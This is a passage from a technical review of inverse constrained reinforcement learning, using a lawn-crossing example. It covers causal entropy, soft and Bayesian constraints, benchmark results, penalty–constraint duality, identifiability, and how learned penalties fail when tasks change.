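Suppose two routes to the gate earn the same reward, but one is icy. A walker on the icy route slides left or right with equal probability and reaches the gate either way. The sum *Z* in the maximum-entropy formula has one term for each trajectory, so the icy route contributes two terms and the dry route one. The model therefore predicts that people will choose the icy route twice as often as the dry one, despite the equal rewards. If people actually split evenly between the routes, a constraint learner may infer that some rule discourages walking on ice.

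Baert and colleagues trace the error to the definition of entropy. A trajectory's entropy comes from both the agent's choices and the environment's response to them. A model that maximises this total is biased towards actions with uncertain and possibly dangerous outcomes. Causal entropy includes only the entropy of the agent's choices, given the state in which it makes them.

McPherson and colleagues built their extension to random environments on causal entropy. Their program works backwards from the last step and calculates

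$$Q_t(s,a)=r(s,a)+\mathbb{E}\big[V_{t+1}(s')\big],\qquad V_t(s)=\ln\!\!\sum_{a\ \text{permitted}}\!\! e^{Q_t(s,a)},\qquad P(a\mid s)=e^{\,Q_t(s,a)-V_t(s)} .$$

*Q* is an action's immediate reward plus the average value *V* of the states *s*′ it may lead to. *V* combines the *Q* of all permitted actions in a state, giving the highest the most weight. The icy and dry routes now have the same *Q* because it averages over the two slides, so the model predicts an even split between the routes.

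A new ban lowers *V* at the starting point, which multiplies the probability of each demonstration by *e* to the power of that drop. For the ban on crossing the lawn, where nothing is random, the factor is about 7.5, the same as in the original method. The program scores all the candidate bans in a single backward pass, so its computing time grows no faster with the size of the problem than before.

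When actions can go wrong by chance, a complete ban on a state may be impossible to obey. McPherson and colleagues therefore use chance constraints, which set a limit ψ on the probability that any single action leads to a given state. The limit ranges from 0 (a complete ban) to 1 (no restriction). The program sets ψ to the highest risk that the expert took in the demonstrations, or higher if a lower limit would leave some state without a permitted action. In principle, this reveals how much risk the expert tolerates. Their grid experiment, in which each move had a 10% chance of going in a random wrong direction, did not test this because they fixed ψ at 0.25 for every state.

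A chance constraint limits the risk of a single step, while a soft constraint limits the average cost of a whole trajectory. On a long trip, small risks at each step add up. If each of ten steps beside the lawn has a 10% chance of landing on the grass, the chance of stepping on it at least once is 65%.

Baert and colleagues extended causal entropy to continuous problems. Their method searches for a policy that earns reward while matching the expert's average features, which a neural network learns. Each feature has a multiplier that rises when the feature is more common in the policy's behaviour than in the expert's. The cost of a step is the sum of its features, each weighted by its multiplier.

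They tested the method on a grid that sometimes ignored the agent's action and moved it to a random neighbouring cell. As these random moves became more frequent, the method earned slightly less reward and broke the constraint slightly more often. Two methods that use ordinary entropy did about as well when there was little randomness but failed when there was more. Chou and colleagues' method found the true constraint every time on a fully predictable grid, but not reliably on one with random moves.

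Methods that use causal entropy still need tuning. In a simulated swimming robot task, Baert and colleagues' agent violated the constraint in 33% of its steps when the entropy weight was 0.00001, 0.2% when it was 0.0001 and 12% when it was 0.001. Someone who did not know the true constraint would have no direct way to tell which weight was right.

### When the expert sometimes breaks the rule

Gaurav and colleagues keep a single lapse from ruling out a ban by learning a soft constraint instead of a hard one. Their program keeps the set Π of all the policies it has trained so far, and adjusts the cost function by solving

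$$\max_{c}\;\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\; C_\pi\quad\text{subject to}\quad C_E\le\epsilon .$$

It finds the lowest-cost policy in the set and raises that policy's cost as far as it can while keeping the expert's average cost within the budget. It then trains a new policy under the adjusted costs and adds it to the set.

In the earlier example, the expert takes the path on 999 walks and crosses the lawn on one. With a budget of 0.01, the program can raise the cost of crossing to at most 10, because the expert's average cost is then exactly 0.01. A policy that stays within the budget can therefore cross on at most one trip in a thousand, which is the expert's own rate. With a budget of 1, the cost would rise to 1,000 and the limit on crossing would be the same.

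This is much better than discarding the rule, but the learner cannot distinguish a lapse from a legitimate exception. It permits one crossing in a thousand whether the walker crossed out of carelessness or to chase a runaway dog. It also doesn't learn when an exception is justified, so a policy could cross without a good reason.

Gaurav and colleagues prove that the procedure reaches a policy equivalent to the expert's if no other policy earns the same reward. Their practical program lacks this guarantee. It replaces the lowest-cost policy with a mixture of all the policies in the set, which is easier to optimise. The mixture gives more weight to the policies least like the expert's, which reduces the conflict over shared steps. The program also replaces the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only when a cost exceeds its limit, which avoids the oscillation. They report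 that the program still converges in their experiments.

### A distribution over constraints

The methods described so far return one constraint even when the data support several. Bayesian methods return a probability for each. If the walker uses the path ten times out of ten, and every set of bans was equally plausible beforehand, the probability that the lawn is off limits is almost 1 and the probability that the detour is off limits is 0.78. If banning both was initially only a quarter as plausible as banning the lawn alone, the probability for the detour falls to 0.47. A single best answer would hide the fact that the detour ban depends on prior assumptions, while the lawn ban is well supported by the data.

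Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown built a method of this kind for problems with a finite number of states. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, the program repeatedly proposes a set of forbidden states and a penalty for entering them, then calculates how probable the demonstrations would be under that proposal. The proposals it keeps form a sample from the distribution. This is impractical in continuous problems because there are too many possible sets.

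*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) uses an approximation instead. For each step, a neural network outputs the two parameters of a Beta distribution over how permissible the step is, from 0 to 1. Beta(2, 2) and Beta(20, 20) both have an average of 0.5, but the second is much narrower, which indicates more confidence. During training, the policy must respect constraints sampled from these distributions, which makes it cautious where the estimates are uncertain.

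Subramanian and colleagues (2024) let the user choose a confidence level. According to the survey, if the user chooses 95%, the program scores each trajectory at the value that its permissibility has a 95% probability of exceeding. That value is about 0.14 for Beta(2, 2) and about 0.37 for Beta(20, 20), so the trajectory whose permissibility is known more precisely scores higher. The aim is to learn a constraint that is, with the chosen probability, at least as strict as the true one. The user can also use this calculation to decide when to stop collecting demonstrations.

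All of these probabilities depend on the assumed model of the expert. If the nominal reward is wrong, more data will still narrow the distribution, and the program may then assign high probability to a false constraint.

### A common benchmark

Until 2022, researchers mostly tested their methods on small problems of their own. The benchmark by Liu and colleagues gave them shared control tasks for five simulated robots and a motorway driving task built from recordings of German traffic. The recordings are used only for the cars around the expert. Nobody knows which constraints the real drivers followed, so Liu and colleagues chose the constraints themselves, trained an artificial expert to obey them and recorded its behaviour.

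The benchmark has two measures. The violation rate is the share of episodes in which the policy breaks the true constraint, and the feasible reward is what the policy earns before its first violation. Each measure is misleading on its own. For example, a policy that never moves the car has a violation rate of zero under a speed limit, even though it makes no progress. The table gives the violation rates over 100 test runs for three methods: the maximum-entropy classifier of Anwar and colleagues, the Beta-distribution method, and a simpler method that adds a learned penalty directly to the reward.

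| Task | True constraint | Classifier | Beta distribution | Penalty in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | position at least −3 | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Ant | position at least −3 | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Pendulum | position at least −0.015 | 73% | 39% | 100% |
| Walker robot | position at least −3 | 19% | 7% | 0% |
| Swimmer | position at most 0.5 | 88% | 59% | 42% |
| Motorway, speed | at most 40 m/s | 31% | 24% | 14% |
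| Motorway, distance | at least 20 m | 41% | 31% | 19% |

The penalty method had the lowest violation rates on the motorway but barely drove. Its feasible rewards were −19.3 and −17.0, compared with −0.9 and 4.6 for the Beta-distribution method. No method performed best on every task. When the expert obeyed the speed and distance limits together, violation rates stayed about the same but rewards fell considerably.

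Liu and colleagues also made the expert act at random some of the time, so that 20%, 50% or 80% of its trajectories contained violations. In the half-cheetah task, the learned policies broke the constraint more often and earned less reward as that share grew. The classifier of Anwar and colleagues was the most robust, although its performance also dropped sharply at 80%. These violations were accidental, whereas people are more likely to break a rule when they gain from it. Such violations would be harder for a learner to discount, because it infers a ban when experts pass up rewarding behaviour.

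Random noise in the robots' movements did less harm. Most methods tolerated fairly high levels of it, and moderate noise sometimes reduced violations by making the learned constraints stricter. Causal entropy may therefore matter mainly when chance plays a large part. On the motorway, where other drivers are unpredictable, Baert and colleagues' method later outperformed the older ones by a wide margin.

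The scores are now mostly of historical interest, but the simplicity of the constraints still affects how to interpret results in this field. Every true constraint in the table is a limit on one number. Liu and colleagues picked the limits so that an agent unaware of them would tend to break them, which these methods need in order to learn a constraint. Real drivers leave more room behind lorries and slow down in heavy traffic, whereas the benchmark's gap is 20 metres in all conditions. Baert and colleagues add that the motorway limits are arbitrary. In some scenarios the car already violates the constraint at the start, so even an agent trained on the true constraint breaks it. Baert and colleagues call for constraints that involve several objects or a particular sequence of events.

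The measures also test the policy rather than the learned constraint, so a policy can score well even if the constraint is wrong everywhere except along the route the policy takes.

### Harder tasks and safer data

Two papers from 2026 report improvements on these methods. In February, Papadopoulos and Vouros addressed a weakness in scoring a whole trajectory by multiplying the scores of its steps. If 99 steps score 1 and one scores 0.01, the product is 0.01, so a single doubtful step makes the whole trajectory look forbidden. An agent trained on such scores gets no credit for returning to safety. A large reward can also cause the opposite error, making a trajectory attractive even if several of its steps are doubtful.

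SafeQIL judges each step separately. A classifier estimates how likely a state is to resemble those in the demonstrations. In familiar states the agent receives the ordinary reward, and in unfamiliar ones it receives a penalty that grows with the unfamiliarity. SafeQIL also caps the estimated value of any action in an unfamiliar state at the value of a similar demonstrated state. The agent therefore can't overrate unfamiliar states, but it still rates an action that leads back to familiar states above one that leads further away.

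SafeQIL was tested on four simulated tasks, each with 40 human demonstrations recorded by keyboard. The table shows the average cost of violations per episode, with the reward in brackets. The unconstrained agent uses soft actor-critic, the standard algorithm that SafeQIL builds on.

| Task | Unconstrained | Beta distribution | SafeQIL | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goals among hazards | 49 (27.5) | 63 (21.9) | 34 (5.3) | 0 (11.4) |
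| Circle inside a boundary | 392 (58.8) | 5 (26.3) | 29 (27.1) | 0 (24.3) |
| Press buttons | 299 (19.5) | 35 (−14.1) | 70 (−3.8) | 0 (14.1) |
| Push an object | 245 (1.5) | 56 (−9.1) | 57 (−0.6) | 0 (7.5) |

SafeQIL reduced costs by 30% to 92% compared with the unconstrained agent, and it usually kept more reward than the Beta-distribution method. It still performed far worse than the people, who never broke a constraint and earned more reward on three of the four tasks. The averages come from only three training runs, and on the button task the cost varied between runs by about as much as its average.

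The older methods did worst on the goal task. The Beta-distribution method and the highest-reward version of Anwar and colleagues' method each had a cost of 63, while the algorithm underlying both had a cost of about 57 to 61 with no constraint. Good scores on limits on a single number evidently did not carry over to a field of scattered hazards.

The October method by Zhang and colleagues needs no unsafe data, because it obtains two kinds of evidence from compliant demonstrations.

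One approach uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which imply that no small change to an optimal route can improve the reward unless a constraint blocks that change. If a walker follows the edge of the lawn when veering onto the grass would save effort, something must forbid veering there. The program trains a neural network to represent a constraint that offsets any incentive to deviate at each demonstrated step.

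The other kind comes from alternatives that the program generates by adding small random changes to the expert's actions in a short stretch of a demonstration. The program predicts where the changed actions would lead, and adds their reward to an estimate of what the agent could still collect afterwards. If the total exceeds the expert's, the program treats the alternative as probably forbidden.

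Zhang and colleagues prove that this inference is valid if the expert is optimal and the predictions of movement and future reward are perfect. The proof shows only that the alternative breaks the constraint somewhere, but the program raises the average constraint score along the whole stretch.

In four simulated mazes, their method averaged 0.707 for overlap between the predicted and true forbidden regions, compared with 0.425 for the main earlier method that learns from a fixed dataset. This score is the area common to both regions divided by the total area they cover, so a perfect match scores 1. For every method, they marked the highest-scoring 15% of the map as forbidden, so the comparison measures how well a method locates the forbidden region more than how well it estimates the region's size.

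In five robot tasks, their method reduced the number of steps that violated the constraint by 35% to 97% compared with the same earlier method. In a version of the ant task, violations fell from 82 to 15 per thousand steps while the reward rose slightly. Their method used 50,000 expert steps. The earlier method used those plus 200,000 steps from policies that might break the constraint, five times as much data in total. On three of the five tasks, though, the reward fell along with the violations.

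If the form of the constraint is known in advance, one demonstration can be enough. For the half-cheetah, whose true limit was −3, a related procedure by Zhang and colleagues recovered −2.98. For the ant, with the same true limit, it returned −2.05, and they link the error to demonstrations that fit the optimality conditions less well. The neural version also needs a known reward that varies smoothly, and its settings need tuning for each environment. Neither version solves the problem of imperfect demonstrators, because a legal shortcut the expert overlooked looks the same as a forbidden one.

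## Can a constraint be told apart from a strong preference?

A walker who always takes the path may regard the lawn as off limits, or may just dislike walking on grass. If the walker always picks the best route, we can't tell which is true from recordings of the walks, because any penalty above 2 points for treading on grass leads to the same routes as a ban.

People do not always pick the best route, though, and their mistakes can help distinguish a ban from a dislike. Under the maximum-entropy model, a walker who dislikes grass will still cross it now and then, so a long run of walks without a crossing favours a ban.

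Suppose the penalty is 5 points. Crossing the lawn then earns −7, which is 3 points less than the path. If the path has a weight of 1, the detour has a weight of *e*⁻² ≈ 0.135 and the lawn a weight of *e*⁻³ ≈ 0.050. The probability of taking the path on one trip is

$$P(\text{path}\mid\text{penalty of 5})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2}+e^{-3}}\approx 0.844,\qquad P(\text{path}\mid\text{ban})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2}}\approx 0.881 .$$

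Over ten walks by the path, the ratio of the two probabilities is (0.881/0.844)¹⁰ ≈ 1.5, which favours a ban over a 5-point penalty only slightly. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely would now put the probability of a ban at 61%.

| Penalty for crossing | Chance of crossing on one trip | Odds for a ban after ten path walks | Path walks needed for odds of 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
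| 3 | 24.5% | 17 to 1 | 11 |
| 5 | 4.2% | 1.5 to 1 | 70 |
| 7 | 0.6% | 1.06 to 1 | about 500 |
| 10 | 0.03% | 1.003 to 1 | about 10,000 |

A weak dislike is easy to rule out. Once the penalty is fairly large, though, each extra point multiplies the number of walks needed to tell it from a ban by about 2.7, so telling them apart soon becomes impractical.

The same ten walks made a ban about 570 million times as probable as no rule. That comparison leaves out a 5-point penalty, under which the walks are about 370 million times as probable as under no rule. Scobee and Sastry's program compares bans only with other bans and with no ban, so its result can be strong evidence that something keeps people off the grass but little evidence that it is a ban rather than a penalty.

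The modest evidence in the table depends on the walker being careless. If the walker sticks to the goal twice as closely (β = 2), the odds for a ban over a 5-point penalty after ten walks fall from 1.5 to 1.02. Recordings of a more competent expert are therefore weaker evidence for distinguishing a ban from a penalty. A penalty also becomes a ban as it grows without limit, so a program that searches for the most likely penalty will keep raising it if the recordings contain no crossings.

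A single crossing of the grass would rule out a ban, unless the learner allows for lapses. If it does, the crossing could be a lapse by someone who accepts the ban or a deliberate choice by someone who merely dislikes walking on grass.

### Why a penalty can stand in for a limit

The lawn is not a special case. Write *R*<sub>π</sub> and *C*<sub>π</sub> for the average total reward and cost of a policy π. Then, under mild conditions,

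$$\max_{\pi:\;C_\pi\le\epsilon} R_\pi \;=\; \min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\max_{\pi}\;\big[R_\pi-\lambda\,(C_\pi-\epsilon)\big].$$

On the left is the best reward available within the budget ε. On the right, an agent with no budget pays λ for each unit of cost above ε and receives λ for each unit below it. The amount λε is the same whatever the agent does, so the agent simply maximises *r* − λ*c*. Mathematicians call this equality strong duality. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual conditions: rewards and costs are bounded, and some policy costs strictly less than the budget. (A hard constraint fails the second condition, but the equality still holds in small finite problems such as the lawn.)

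With a budget of 0.25, the best reward on the lawn problem is −3.5. If λ is 1, the agent on the right crosses the lawn every time, and the bracket is −3 + 0.25 = −2.75. If λ is 3, the agent keeps to the path, and the bracket is −4 + 0.75 = −3.25. The bracket is lowest at λ = 2, where it is −4 + 0.5 = −3.5, the same as the best reward within the budget.

The equality holds because agents can mix policies. Tossing a coin to choose between two policies gives their average reward and average cost. So if we plot every policy as a point, with cost along the bottom and reward up the side, the points fill a region with no dents. The best policy within the budget lies on the region's upper edge, and λ is the slope of the edge there. If we subtract λ times each policy's cost from its reward, no other policy scores higher. In the lawn example, the edge runs straight from the path (cost 0, reward −4)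 to the lawn (cost 1, reward −2), so the slope is 2.

Duality guarantees that the two problems have the same best value, but not that they have the same best policies. At a penalty of exactly 2, crossing on a quarter of trips is optimal, but so is crossing on every trip.

For maximum-entropy agents, even this difference disappears. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) prove in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an agent with a budget behaves exactly like an agent with no budget and the right penalty, provided that some policy stays strictly under the budget and the agent's objective includes a term that gives it a single best policy. The maximum-entropy model's bonus for randomness is such a term. For example, a maximum-entropy walker with a budget of 0.245 crossings per trip crosses the lawn on 24.5% of trips, takes the path on 66.5%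 and takes the detour on 9%. A walker with no budget and a 3-point penalty for grass does exactly the same, so no amount of data from this one task could separate them. Under this model, only a complete ban can be told apart from a penalty, because a walker facing a penalty would still cross sometimes.

### Constraint learning as reward learning

If a penalty can do the work of a limit, a program may not need to learn a cost function and a multiplier separately. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that for a broad class of cost functions it does not. Let *J*(π, *f*) be the average total of a function *f* under policy π, and let π<sub>E</sub> be the expert's policy. Their result is

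$$\max_{c\in\mathcal F}\;\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\min_{\pi}\big[J(\pi_E,r-\lambda c)-J(\pi,r-\lambda c)\big]\;=\;\max_{c\in\mathcal F}\;\min_{\pi}\big[J(\pi_E,r-c)-J(\pi,r-c)\big].$$

The left side is the three-level training problem of ICRL, and the right side has only two levels because it has no multiplier. The equality holds if the set ℱ of allowed cost functions is a convex cone, meaning that adding two members, or multiplying one by any non-negative number, gives another member.

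Setting λ to 1 on the left gives the right side, so the left side is at least as large as the right. The right side is also at least as large as the left, because λ*c* belongs to ℱ whenever *c* does, and the search on the right therefore already covers every combination of λ and *c* on the left.

The second half of the theorem links the simpler problem to IRL when rewards and costs are weighted sums of the same features, with any weights allowed. Hugessen and colleagues use a standard theorem to swap the order of the maximum and the minimum, which turns the problem into IRL with the nominal reward kept in. Any solution to that IRL problem also solves the ICRL problem. The program only has to learn a correction to the nominal reward, which is why Yue, Wang and colleagues call the method inverse reward correction.

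A learner that can make costs arbitrarily large does not need a multiplier. Anwar and colleagues' classifier gives each step a cost of at most 1. That cannot outweigh the 2 points saved by crossing the lawn, so the program needs a multiplier to scale the cost up. Without the cap, the program could set the cost to 5.

Hugessen and colleagues tested the idea on the five simulated robots from the 2022 benchmark, training each version with five random seeds. Their basic version was maximum-entropy IRL with the learned cost kept between 0 and 20. An improved version replaced this cap with a penalty for assigning any cost to the expert's steps. It also used separate networks to estimate future rewards and future costs, and periodically reset the last layer of the cost network so the estimates could adjust as the learned cost changed.

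Over all the robots, the basic version had a lower violation rate than the classifier, and the difference was statistically significant on three of four summary statistics. The improved version also earned more reward than the classifier before its first violation, and that difference was significant on all four. Most of its gain over the basic version came from the penalty for assigning costs to the expert's steps.

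In the 2022 benchmark, the classifier performed best when experts sometimes broke the rule. Hugessen and colleagues repeated that test on the half-cheetah with the same three sets of demonstrations (20%, 50% and 80% violating). Their improved version and the classifier both kept violations near zero on all three sets. The improved version earned more reward on each set, but results varied so much between seeds that the difference was significant only at 20%. The older method, which adds a learned penalty to the reward, earned no reward before its first violation on any set. Its failure seems to have come from how it was built, since the improved version also learns a penalty and worked with the same data.

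The experiments are weaker evidence than the theorem. Hugessen and colleagues trained their policies with a different reinforcement-learning algorithm from the one used for the classifier's results. When they ran the classifier with their own algorithm, it did badly, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of removing the multiplier. They also report large differences between seeds and poor results on the pendulum, and they conclude that IRL is competitive but do not claim that it is always better. The true constraints were mostly limits on the robot's position, which any reasonable penalty can represent.

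"Constraint" and "penalty" still mean different things despite the theorem. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of models of how people travel, warns that formal equivalence does not imply inferential equivalence. Two methods may produce the same policy but give different accounts of what the traveller wanted and what the traveller could not do. For example, "grass carries a 5-point penalty for this walker" and "the lawn is off limits" give the same result for every walk in this task but different results for some walks in other tasks.

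Researchers also disagree about how easily a learned penalty can be turned back into a constraint. Hugessen and colleagues point out that their cost function equals the one ICRL would learn, up to a scale factor, so a user can remove it from the reward and impose it as a constraint. Liu and colleagues argue that this may save no work, because separating the cost from its multiplier requires the optimal multiplier, and finding that is equivalent to solving the original constrained problem. The scale matters most for soft constraints. If the budget is zero, costs of 1 and 5 forbid the same things, but the effect of a budget of 0.25 depends on the cost's scale.

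### What the demonstrations settle and what they leave open

A single best-fitting cost function doesn't show how many others fit equally well. In *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Li and Liu (2024) describe the whole set of feasible cost functions. They start with an action's reward advantage, which is how much more reward the expert would collect by taking that action once and then carrying on as usual. For the walker at the start of a trip, the lawn has an advantage of +2, the path 0 and the detour −2.

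They then compare the costs of the actions in the same way. Let *Q*<sup>c</sup>(*s*, *a*) be the expected total cost of taking action *a* in state *s* and following the expert afterwards, and *V*<sup>c</sup>(*s*) the expected total cost of following the expert from *s* onward. The action's extra cost is *Q*<sup>c</sup>(*s*, *a*) − *V*<sup>c</sup>(*s*). It includes costs that arise later, so a step that is harmless in itself but leads onto the lawn also has an extra cost.

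| Action | In the lawn example | Extra cost, *Q*<sup>c</sup> − *V*<sup>c</sup> |
|---|---|---|
| The expert takes it | Path | Must be zero |
| The expert never takes it, and it would earn more | Lawn | Must be above zero |
| The expert never takes it, and it would earn the same or less | Detour | Open, but zero or less by convention |

The first two rows follow from the assumption that the expert is optimal. The third depends on the usual preference for few constraints, which Yue, Li and Liu include in their definition of the feasible set. Without that preference, a rule against the detour would fit the demonstrations just as well.

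"Learning constraints and process norms from demonstrations with inverse constrained reinforcement learning" reports experiments on four grids with known constraints. On two of them, the learned constraint never fully matched the true one. The cells it missed had no effect on the expert's best route.

The demonstrations provide even less information about the size of a cost. For a hard constraint, Yue, Li and Liu show that the cost of a forbidden action equals its reward advantage times ζ, which can be any positive number, so the cost of crossing the lawn could be 0.02 or 2,000.

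Yue, Wang and colleagues work out the matching set for penalties. A correction to the reward is feasible if adding it leaves no action better than the expert's. If the correction leaves the path's reward unchanged, it must take at least 2 points from crossing the lawn, and it may take any amount from the detour or add up to 2 points to it. The same set of walks therefore fits every positive cost with a budget of zero and every penalty of 2 points or more, and gives no evidence for one description over the other.

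The penalty is easier to learn, at least in theory. Yue, Wang and colleagues derive upper limits on how many samples each method needs to reach a given accuracy, and the limit for ICRL is larger by a factor of about 1/(1 − γ)², or 100 when γ = 0.9. ICRL needs the extra samples to estimate reward advantages, which it uses to determine which actions need a cost. These are worst-case guarantees, so the gap in practice may be much smaller.

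Yue, Li and Liu prove that under a soft constraint, if some action the expert never takes would earn more reward, the expert must already be using the whole budget. Otherwise the expert could earn more by taking that action occasionally. Their description of the feasible set covers a soft constraint only if the expert never randomises. For example, suppose the walker has a budget of 0.25 and crosses the lawn on a quarter of trips. The expert now takes both routes, so the first row of the table would give them equal costs, although crossing costs 1 and the path costs 0.

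### When the constraint is known but the reward is not

ICRL avoids much of this ambiguity by assuming that the expert's reward is known. Shah and colleagues call this assumption restrictive, since observers rarely know exactly what somebody wants. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study the reverse problem, in which the learner knows the constraint and infers the reward. Knowing the constraint can make the reward harder to identify than in ordinary IRL.

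Ordinary IRL already has a blind spot called potential shaping. Give every state *s* an arbitrary number η(*s*), and change the reward to

$$r'(s,a)=r(s,a)+\eta(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\eta(s')\big],$$

where *s*′ is the next state. Suppose γ is 1, η is 5 on the grass and η is 0 everywhere else. The walker now pays 5 points on stepping onto the lawn and gets 5 points back on stepping off it. Every crossing ends at the gate, so the total reward for each route stays the same and so does the walker's behaviour. Yet somebody who read only the first half of this reward function would conclude that the walker hates grass.

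The same cancellation happens in general, because each state's number enters once with a plus sign and once, a step earlier, with a minus sign. Over a whole run, everything cancels except the number for the starting state, which no policy can change. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that demonstrations from maximum-entropy experts therefore identify a reward only up to potential shaping, however rich the data. Costs can vary in a similar way. In Yue, Li and Liu's formula for feasible costs, soft constraints add a term with exactly the form of potential shaping, with the expert's expected future cost in place of η.

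An active constraint, meaning one whose budget the expert has used up, adds a second kind of ambiguity. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example with two actions, one earning 0 and the other 2, where a known rule lets the agent take the better action at most 75% of the time. A maximum-entropy agent without this rule would take it 88% of the time, so the rule holds the agent to exactly 75%.

An observer who ignores the rule sees odds of 3 to 1 and infers that the better action is worth ln 3 ≈ 1.1 points more, when the true difference is 2. An observer who accounts for the rule can infer only that the difference is at least 1.1 points, a range that includes the true value. The difference could be 2 points or 200, because an agent that has reached the limit behaves the same however much more it prefers the better action.

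The general theorem extends this result to any number of constraints. If a reward explains the expert's behaviour, the learner can add any positive multiple of an active constraint's cost function to it, and that behaviour remains optimal. The learner therefore can't tell how strong a preference is when a constraint limits how far the expert can act on it.

Assumptions about the reward can remove this ambiguity. In a simulated grid of 36 cells with two restricted areas, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour put the true reward in two cells at the edge. When the program could place rewards only in the 20 edge cells, it recovered the true reward almost perfectly. When it could place them in any cell, the learned reward was slightly off. Programs that ignored the constraints learned quite different rewards, because they had to represent the restricted areas as penalties in the reward. The near-perfect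 result required knowing the constraints, how the agent moves and where rewards could be, and few observers of real behaviour know all three.

### Behaviour that gives a limit away

In one situation, a limit produces behaviour that a penalty does not. Suppose an agent has two actions, one with a reward and a cost of 1 and the other with a reward and a cost of 0, and the budget is 0.5. If the agent takes the first action with probability *p*, its expected reward and expected cost are both *p*, so the best it can do is choose each action half the time.

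Replace the budget with a penalty λ, and the expected reward becomes (1 − λ)*p*. If λ is below 1, the agent does best by always taking the first action. If λ is above 1, it does best by never taking it. At exactly 1, every value of *p* is equally good. Changing the reward in some other way does not help, because the expected reward is always a straight line in *p*. A straight line is highest at one of its ends or is level throughout, so no reward makes an even mixture the only best choice.

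The same is true of larger problems, because every ordinary MDP has at least one optimal policy that never randomises, while some constrained MDPs have only optimal policies that do. *ReLOAD* (2023), a paper on algorithms for constrained problems, uses "scalarization fallacy" for the idea that one can find the right multipliers, fold the constraints into a single reward and solve the result as an ordinary MDP. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives an example in which an agent has to divide its time equally among three states. With the correct multipliers, the agent earns the same reward in every state, so staying in one state for ever is just as optimal as dividing its time equally.

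This matters for safety because in some constrained problems, every reward IRL could return has an optimal policy that breaks the constraint, as Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) prove in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*. In the two-action example, IRL has to assign both actions the same reward to explain the even mixture. An agent trained on that reward could then take the costly action every time, twice as often as the budget allows.

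An observer who knows the nominal reward can therefore treat a steady mixture as evidence of a budget. A penalty could explain the mixture only if it were exactly 1, since 0.99 or 1.01 would lead to quite different behaviour. Even then, the agent would have no preference among mixtures, so something else would have to explain why it settled on one half.

This evidence depends on the expert being a strict maximiser. A maximum-entropy agent that values two actions equally has only one best policy, which is to choose each half the time. An observer who allows for erratic behaviour would therefore mistake a budget for indifference. In the lawn example, by contrast, only an erratic walker's behaviour could distinguish a ban from a penalty. Both kinds of evidence are of little use unless the observer knows how erratic the expert is.

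The test also fails for hard constraints. Forbidding some actions outright leaves an ordinary MDP with fewer choices, and that MDP has a deterministic optimal policy. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that for any fixed deterministic policy, some Markovian reward makes it optimal. Strong preferences can therefore always explain the behaviour of an expert who simply obeys a ban. This is a problem for the study of norms, because many norms are bans. People who keep to a budget may also alternate instead of choosing at random, for example by crossing the lawn every other day, and then the rule depends on history.

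A limit and a penalty differ much more in how they rank the policies the expert did not choose. In the lawn example with a budget of 0.25, we can compare three walkers with one who crosses on exactly 25% of trips and otherwise takes the path.

| Walker | Average reward | Average cost | Within the budget? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses on 25% of trips | −3.5 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Always takes the path | −4 | 0 | Yes |
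| Always takes the detour | −6 | 0 | Yes |
| Crosses on 26% of trips | −3.48 | 0.26 | No |

The limit ranks the walkers in the order shown, with the one who breaks it at the bottom. No penalty can reproduce this order, because it would have to be below 2 to rank crossing on 25% of trips above always taking the path, and above about 9.7 to rank crossing on 26% of trips below always taking the detour. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markovian reward can reproduce a constraint's ranking of all policies, except in degenerate cases such as a constraint that every policy satisfies.

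Demonstrations show only the top of this ranking. To find out whether the walker has a limit or a dislike, we could ask the walker which is worse, crossing slightly too often or always taking the long way round. We can't learn the answer from recordings of a walker who does neither.

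## What happens when a learned constraint is used in a new situation?

A ban and a well-chosen penalty can produce the same behaviour in the task where a program learned them, but they may lead to different behaviour when the task changes. Liu and colleagues illustrate this in their survey with an agent choosing between two routes. The shorter route passes through a certain state and earns 10 points, and the longer one avoids that state and earns 9. The expert always takes the longer route. A ban on the state would explain this choice, and so would any penalty above 1 point. If the program learns a penalty of 1.5, the shorter route is worth 8.5, so the agent takes the longer one, as it would under a ban.

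Now suppose the longer route's reward falls to 8. The agent with the penalty compares 8.5 with 8 and goes through the state that the expert always avoided. The agent with the ban still takes the longer route.

A larger penalty would have worked for longer, but the demonstrations show only that the penalty is more than 1, so any margin above that comes from the learning program rather than the expert. The ban could also be a mistake. If the expert merely disliked the state by 1.5 points, the expert would switch to the shorter route too, and an agent that had learned a ban would lose half a point by taking the longer one.

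### When a penalty stops working

Yue and colleagues studied this problem in their 2025 comparison of ICRL with inverse reward correction, which adds a learned penalty to the nominal reward. One of their examples is a grid two cells wide and five cells high. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and earns 10 points for reaching the top left corner. A hard constraint forbids the middle cell of the left column. The discount factor is 0.7, so each step of delay reduces the value of the goal by 30%.

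After one step up, the agent can continue straight through the forbidden cell or go around by the right-hand column, which is two steps longer. Going straight is worth 0.7² × 10 = 4.9, and going around is worth 0.7⁴ × 10 = 2.4. A penalty of 3 reduces the value of going straight to 1.9, so the agent goes around.

Yue and colleagues then raised the goal's reward to 20 and made the agent's moves unreliable in four cells, three of them on the longer route. Going straight was now worth 6.8 even after the penalty, while going round was worth 4.0, so the agent entered the forbidden cell. Even if every move were reliable, the penalty would fail once the goal was worth slightly more than 12, because the advantage of going straight, about a quarter of the goal's reward, would then exceed the penalty.

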